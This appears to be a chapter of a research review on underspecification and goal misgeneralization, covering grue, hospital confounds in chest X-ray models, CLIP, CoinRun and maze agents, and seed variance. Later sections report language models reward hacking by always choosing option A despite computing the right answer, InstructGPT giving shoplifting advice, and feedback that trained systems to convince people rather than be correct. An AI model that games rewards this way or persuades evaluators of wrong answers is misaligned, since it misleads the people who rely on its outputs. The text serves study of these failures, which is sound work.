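One objection is that this is true of all induction, including human induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with the invented word "grue", which *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. One reason to prefer "green" is that it is the simpler idea, but Goodman replied that which idea is simpler depends on the language. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would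 find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

Aaronson and colleagues give a machine learning version. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. A rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow would fit the training data, though nobody seriously expects a real network to learn it.

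The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the problem by showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). Ebtekar and colleagues apply their count to a series of learning problems and find that, without some prior bias, knowing the solutions to earlier problems gives no reason to favour any particular solution to the next one.

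The objection is correct, so the size of $F^*$ is a poor measure of risk. A remaining rule matters only if the pipeline might return it and deployment would include situations where it fails. The yellow-pixel rule would certainly fail in deployment, but no ordinary pipeline would return it. The texture rule is a real danger because gradient descent moves towards it from zero weights, and rough circles may well appear in deployment.

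A theorem from Aaronson and colleagues makes this reply more precise. They assume that the intended rule uses at most $k$ of the $n$ input features, and that the learner considers only rules that also use at most $k$. Given enough training examples, any such rule that fits them is also accurate on a new distribution if the features that it or the intended rule uses have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with $n$.

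Sparsity is a good reason to prefer green to grue, because green depends only on the stone, while grue also depends on the date. It doesn't help choose between the shape rule and the texture rule, because each uses one feature. The guarantee also fails once rough circles appear, because shape and texture then no longer vary together as they did in training.

Ebtekar and colleagues prefer a bias towards "accessible" predictors, those with a short description given the information and tools already at hand. This too would favour green over grue, but texture may be just as accessible as shape. People can also misjudge what is accessible to a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's problem to the discovery that deep networks respond to features humans find incomprehensible. A rule that looks as contrived as grue to a person could be easy for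 a network, so only experiments can establish which rules a pipeline is likely to return.

### New hospitals, new cues

When a model fails at a new hospital, a common remedy is to add that hospital's data to the training set. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this remedy on four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different source and with at least 100,000 images. They trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on the same held-out images from the two hospitals, divided into four groups (with and without the disease at each hospital), and recorded accuracy in the worst group. They did this for every ordered pair of hospitals and nine diagnostic labels, with three seeds each.

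Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

Their explanation is that merging the datasets makes the hospital an image came from a cue for pneumonia. About 6.8% of the images from one hospital show pneumonia, against 1.3% from another. Within one hospital's data, the features that identify the hospital are the same in every image, so they can't help predict disease. In the merged data, an image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second. A network that uses this cue should improve on sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and get worse on healthy patients at the first and sick patients at the second. Compton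 and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where accuracy fell.

The cue is also easy to find. A network trained to identify the hospital from the central 8-by-8-pixel patch of an image was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four hospitals.

This case is partly a structural conflict, because the hospital does help predict the disease in the merged data. The researchers therefore also discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of them. The loss of images may explain some of the shortfall. The networks were also weak overall, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia, so these results may not carry over to better detectors.

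### From memorising to the wrong rule

More variety can also resolve one ambiguity but create another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "my cat does chase the birds that do sing" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it can follow the correct English rule and move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "does my cat chase the birds that do sing?" They differ on "my cat that doesn't sleep does purr", where moving the first auxiliary produces "doesn't my cat that sleep does purr?" The training questions included no cases where the rules differ.

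The researchers also trained the models to repeat statements unchanged, and varied only these statements. Some had a relative clause in the middle, between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about the cat that doesn't sleep. Others had it at the end. Repeating a statement doesn't directly show which verb to move in a question, but the mix of statements largely determined which rule the models learned. All 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule when no repeated statement had a clause in the middle, but the models strongly favoured that rule when every repeated statement had one there. All the models scored 100% on held-out ambiguous questions.

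Qin and colleagues then varied the number of distinct sentence structures among 50,000 repeated statements, all with a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the correct rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the distinguishing questions swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule.

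In another version, 99% of the repeated statements had the clause at the end, and the researchers varied the structures in the remaining 1%. With more diversity, the models again went from memorising to following a general rule, but this time they learned to move the first auxiliary. The diversity of the data alone would not have predicted this difference between the two versions.

When the two kinds of statement were mixed, the outcome depended on the random seed. When 10% of the repeated statements had the clause at the end, some runs settled near 0% on the distinguishing questions, some settled near 100%, and others kept fluctuating.

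Every training question still fit both rules for forming questions, so the added statements did not exclude either rule. They changed which rule the pipeline tended to produce, much as earlier training does in language models. The experiments used an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger models.

### Web-scale data

Web data are so varied that training on them can appear to solve the problem. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP also did better on several other shifted tests than the usual linear trend would predict from its ImageNet accuracy.

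Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some networks on these images with captions and others on the same images with class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP, so learning from captions was not the cause.

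Fang and colleagues also used 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. A network that learned first from the images alone, and then from labels found by simple word matching, averaged 18.8%. Changing the number of images only moves a model along the line, so it did not explain CLIP's robustness either. After further experiments on prompts and the loss function, they concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more diverse training distribution.

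This leaves open whether the diversity led CLIP to learn more general features or the web simply contained images like those in the tests. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations for one kind of shift, from photographs to renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained a classifier to sort 200 million web images and found that at least 8% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and removed misplaced images from the tests.

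| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is little reason to think that more natural images would close the gap. Adding them did help somewhat, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

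Most of CLIP's advantage on renditions therefore came from having renditions in its training data. This is an improvement for someone who needs to classify sketches. But once sketches are in the training data, accuracy on them is ordinary held-out performance and provides little evidence about styles that the web lacks. Differences between runs also remain at scale, as they did for BiT.

### Shifts that leave the same trace

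If training leaves several rules standing, an engineer could wait until deployment and use the incoming inputs, which have no labels yet, to choose between them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, developed a method of this kind and identified a limit that applies to all such methods. In their main example, an outcome $Y$ has a visible cause $C_2$ and a hidden cause $C_1$. In a hospital, $C_1$ might be the severity of an illness, and $X$ a laboratory reading that partly reflects it:

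$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

Let $C_1$, $C_2$ and the two error terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone is $C_2$ itself, with a mean squared error of 2. Adding the laboratory reading $X$ changes the best prediction to $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$ and reduces the error to 1.5.

Now suppose that the variance of $X$ rises by 8 at a new hospital. If the rise comes from less precise laboratory measurements, the predictor that uses $X$ has an error of 3.5, while the one that ignores it still has an error of 2. If it comes from greater variation in the severity of illness between patients, the predictor that uses $X$ again has an error of 3.5, but the one that ignores it now has an error of 10.

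The engineer should drop $X$ in one case and keep it in the other, but $C_2$ and $X$ have the same joint distribution in both, so no rule that relies on unlabelled inputs can make the right choice each time. Labelled training data from both kinds of hospital would not help, because the engineer still could not tell from a new hospital's inputs which kind it was. In simulations of this situation, the error of Zuo and Wang's method fell between those of always using $X$ and never using it.

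The method does better when different shifts change the inputs in different ways. In one such simulation, its average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using $X$ and 3.38 for never using it. When the shifts change the inputs in the same way, the engineer needs other information, such as a record that the laboratory changed its equipment or some known outcomes from the new hospital.

### Checking new data

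Before relying on a new batch of data, an engineer can list the cues that could predict the label and count, for each pair, the examples in which they disagree. In the blocks example, colour and shape disagree in the red squares, but shape and texture still vary together, so the next blocks to add are rough circles or smooth squares.

The list should include the source of the data. Compton and colleagues found that, for most diseases, adding data from another hospital tended to do more harm the rarer the disease was there relative to the original hospital. Comparing label frequencies across sources is therefore an easy first check. Training a network to identify each example's source is another check, and it can detect cues that people cannot see.

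These checks can reveal an ambiguity but cannot prove that none remains, because nobody can list every cue a network might use. Having a lot of variation does not make the checks unnecessary, because a video game's levels can differ in everything except the position of the coin the agent is supposed to collect.

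## What goals do agents learn when several goals fit the reward?

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

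The reward function was correct, since it paid for the coin and nothing else. But a reward function influences an agent only through the rewards it gives in training. Let $R$ pay for touching the coin and $R'$ for reaching the spot at the end of the level. In training these always happen together, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{level}\sim P}\,[G_R(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{level}\sim P}\,[G_{R'}(\pi)]$$

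where $G_R$ is the return under $R$ and $P$ is the distribution of training levels. Training on $R$ is therefore the same computation as training on $R'$. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level would have got the same agent, and would have been happy with it.

Two goals can also be hard to separate even when the rewards distinguish between them, because pursuing either can earn nearly as much in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shields earn nothing, and the agent had plenty of chances to learn this. But it trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, so always preferring shields to apples did nearly as well as preferring them only while monsters remained. The rewards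 therefore identified the reward function but left the policy underspecified. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

Another of their examples is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights that explain its record of her choices. It scores each flight as $\theta_c \times \text{price} + \theta_s \times \text{stops} + \theta_n \times \text{night}$, where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes stops most of all. In both training examples she picked a non-stop night flight over two flights with one stop, which tells the assistant only that

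$$3\theta_c \ge \theta_s, \qquad \theta_n \ge \theta_c + \theta_s, \qquad \theta_c + \theta_n \ge \theta_s$$

The weights (1, −5, 2) satisfy all three conditions, but they describe someone who likes high prices and night flights. Suppose the next choice is between two non-stop flights, a day flight at a price of 3 and a night flight at a price of 9. These score −3 and −12 with Alice's weights, but 3 and 11 with the assistant's. The assistant therefore books the night flight, although Alice would strongly prefer the day flight.

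### Defining goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities after a distribution shift but earns a low reward, because it acts as if it were maximising some other reward function. To make "acts as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through its environment. Either an agent with some goal $R$ produced it, or a "device" $d$ did, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything:

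$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers checked this on paths they constructed in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. In larger environments the sums quickly become impossible to compute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition sets no threshold for a "low" reward.

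Shah and colleagues give a looser definition of goal misgeneralization that also covers systems trained without rewards. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it does well at the corresponding task, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, even though the system is capable of the intended task. A system counts as capable if a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task well, a criterion the researchers call provisional. In one of their examples, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit both the goal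 of asking for whatever is missing and the goal of asking at least one question.

The capability condition separates goal misgeneralization from loss of competence. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect the mistake.

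Goal misgeneralization also differs from having the wrong reward function. Scoring the behaviour with the reward function used in training can tell them apart. The Tetris program that paused the game would score well, because the reward was at fault, but an agent that runs past the coin scores badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its example of a wrong reward is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

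This test can be hard to apply to a real system. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the raters had mostly seen harmless questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But the raters were also told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers were just noisy.

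### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Showing that an agent has missed the intended goal is easier than identifying the goal it has instead. Every policy maximises some utility function, because one can always write a function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this trivial result by restricting utility functions to variables other than the actions, such as the state of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this still leaves too many goals consistent with the same behaviour. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

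Competing descriptions of an agent's goal matter for predicting its behaviour only where they predict different behaviour, and an experimenter can often create such a situation. In CoinRun, the agent might have learned either to move right or to move to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

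The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Langosco and colleagues accept that goals they did not test might explain the behaviour equally well.

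An agent's choices also depend on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents whose goal is known and whose beliefs about their training environment are accurate. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants the patient to recover. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is being held at a fixed level by another drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit every training observation but give different success rates for these patients, 20% for A and 80% for B in one model, and 80% for A and 40% for B in the other. Someone who had watched the AI throughout training and knew its goal therefore could not predict which treatment it would choose.

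An unexpected choice after a shift may reflect a different belief rather than a different goal. The CoinRun agent could be seeking the end of the level, or seeking the coin with a fixed expectation of where coins are. These two descriptions predict the same behaviour for an agent this simple, but would predict different behaviour for an agent that could be told where the coin is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a step towards separating beliefs from goals by judging behaviour against what the agent internally represents, as well as against the true state of the environment.

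### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in three more environments.

| Rewarded for | Regularity in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually missing the coin |
| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
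| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | Target both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89% figure comes from 102 runs and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The designer might have wanted either object, so this case counts as misgeneralization only if the line was the intended goal.

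In the keys environment, the agent learned to pursue keys, which had only been a means to the reward. Every key opened a chest in training, so picking up another one was always useful. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. They expect agents in general to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

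All of these agents trained on highly varied levels, and Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires this variety. Without it, an agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail in a new level. Varied layouts made the agents competent, but separating the coin from the end of the level requires placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the agents apparently touched coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it.

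### Retraining with a new seed

Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random seeds. This could mean that the pipeline has a strong inductive bias, as with the image networks that relied on colour in every run. It could also mean that the test did not reveal differences between the agents.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the yellow gem result by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, and this completely erased the line in about half of the levels they sampled and the gem in about a fifth. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect runs in which the agent could see only one of the objects. They then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents to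 reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the original finding does not depend on the flaw.

When the researchers gave the same 100 agents a choice between the yellow gem and a green line, many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. All had learned to reach the yellow line, and most remained competent in the new test. Anyone who tested them only with the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

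The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from how a computer stores colour. Each picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one, and the choice is arbitrary. To an agent that relies on green, a green line looks exactly like its target and a red line is hard to see. When the maze had a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variance in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

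That explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one grid contains any information about the target. They expected no ambiguity, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers do not know why.

They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels, so a preference this strong is not measurement noise. Its frequency is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. They also found this agent by searching many comparisons for anything unusual. Even so, a team that trained ten or fifty agents would probably never have seen one like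 it.

### Goals from earlier training

Most large AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training in stages affects an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to move through small mazes and reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, repeating the test 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The pairs included objects with a colour and shapes that the agents had never seen.

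Nothing in the training rewards determines how an agent should choose between, say, a blue ring and a green diamond, so its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$, as in chess ratings, so that the agent picks A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Scores like these can describe an agent only if its preferences are roughly consistent. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it must also usually pick A over C. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object picked more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. So the agents had fairly coherent preferences about choices they had never faced. A network that responded a certain amount to redness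 and a certain amount to crosses would produce consistent rankings too, even without a plan.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers had favoured colour, so there seems to be no general rule about which of the two features models favour.

Agents trained in two stages kept the goals they had learned in the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, and the same pattern held on average across all the two-stage agents. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned a weaker preference for the second object's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value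 red more, but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers $w$, one for each colour and shape. In the simplest form of the method, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its two features. Each stage of training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level, splitting the increase equally between those features. If that level is 1 and all the numbers start at zero, a first stage that rewards a red diamond adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. If the next stage rewards a red cross, that object already has a value of 0.5, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each.

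| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This reproduces the persistence of earlier goals and the effects of a shared feature, but it can't reproduce the stronger influence of shape because it treats every feature alike. Blue and diamond keep their values because no diamonds or blue objects appear in the second stage, so training doesn't lower them, just as it didn't move the two-cue model's weights along the line of perfect rules. The last two rows show why order matters when the objects share a feature.

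The full method adds a matrix, fitted to the data, that lets some features be learned faster than others and training on one feature affect the value of another. On training histories not used in the fitting, its average prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming every outcome is equally likely and 0.207 for a version that considered only the last stage. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.155, so the order made little difference overall. Brown and Young also fitted the method only to one-stage agents, and it still worked on two-stage agents, with an error of 0.185.

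The study's main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any single agent's preferences could be due as much to chance as to its training history. The averages over many histories are more reliable. The study also used only one architecture and one learning algorithm.

### What carries over from mazes

The maze experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and pursue it competently. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their own examples to produce this failure. The specific proxies the agents learned are also unlikely to appear in other kinds of systems. For example, a preference that comes from the red and green channels of an image has no obvious counterpart in a system that works with text.

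A more general difference is that these agents started from random weights. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a large stock of behaviours from earlier training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse this situation by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and expected reward $r_i$. Training changes only the weights. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest possible reward $r^*$, and the mixture as a whole earns $\bar r$ on average, then

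$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r)$$

Until the average reaches the maximum, the right-hand side is positive whenever $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$. The policy that was more common at the start therefore gains on the other, although both earn the same reward. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so this is at best a rough picture. But it suggests that a language model's final goal may depend heavily on the tendencies it had before.

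In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of CoinRun. They rewarded ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for correct answers to multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They tested the models on problems with shuffled options. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is larger than one of these Qwen models and smaller than the other.

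Some of the models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. Mishra and colleagues found this on 19% of test questions when they checked the numbers automatically, and on 66% when another language model judged the reasoning. So the failure fits Shah and colleagues' definition, although "choose A" is more like a habit than a goal in the ordinary sense. The training schedule may have encouraged this behaviour, because the models first learned to give only a letter and didn't write out their reasoning before answering until the last stage.

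The habit also persisted, much as early goals did in the mazes. Mishra and colleagues trained the models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. Many recovered on maths problems, but two of the three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still chose A on about 84% of a small set of questions from other subjects.

Language models can also differ between seeds, though most of the evidence is about competence. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* compares public versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their pretraining seed. After the same fine-tuning, they scored between 30% and 54% on questions that required combining two facts in a new way. No one knows whether the goals of the largest models vary as much, because training one of them hundreds of times would be far too expensive. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore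 warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour might no longer hold if its developers retrained it with another seed.

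## How much variety makes an agent learn the intended goal?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because the coin had been at the far right of every training level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made agents miss the coin far less often, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's range instead, letting it appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. After training, their agents collected coins placed anywhere in a level. The training levels were still ambiguous, since an agent could have learned to run to the last fifth and then look for the coin. The pipeline evidently led the agents to learn the simpler rule of going to the coin.

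The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy even in training. It still brought the agent close to the cheese, which may be why agents kept doing it.

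Sometimes longer training episodes provide enough variety. In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the agents that hoarded shields had trained on episodes of only 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also met situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Training on one object after another can have the opposite effect and give an agent more goals. Brown and Young found that agents trained on objects with a wider range of colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object. Each training maze held a single object, so the agents never had to choose between features during training.

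### Average return and rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows when a small share of varied levels can fail to rule out a proxy goal. Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, scaled between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best attainable return on the intended goal.

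For example, the intended goal might be for a mouse to reach some cheese, and the proxy goal might be to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest path achieves both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there without ever getting the cheese.

Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. Goal misgeneralization is most concerning when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. Because training is never perfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it produces a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal.

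The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, every maze is solvable, and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 however long it takes. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 in training. This is 0.01 below the best possible average, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so training could return this policy. If 90% of deployment levels have the cheese elsewhere, the policy's average return there falls to 0.1.

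Raising $\alpha$ to 0.03 would exclude that policy, but not one that ignores the cheese in two thirds of the distinguishing levels, because its average loss over all training levels is only 0.02. In general, the average loss on distinguishing levels can be as high as $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this limit is still 0.2 when one training level in ten is distinguishing.

The theorem describes what the training objective permits and ignores inductive bias, so a share below $\varepsilon$ can still be enough if the pipeline favours the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar lemma that if the training environment fits more than one goal, the agent may pursue the wrong one in other environments.

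### Worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare average return with an objective based on regret, which they calculate separately for each level:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the distribution of levels, $\Lambda$, that makes its average regret as high as possible. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

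$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)]$$

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so this minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum then has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. This is their second theorem, and it does not involve $\alpha$. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

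In the example, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The policy of going to the corner would have a regret of 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Any policy that meets the tolerance must earn at least 0.98 in every maze.

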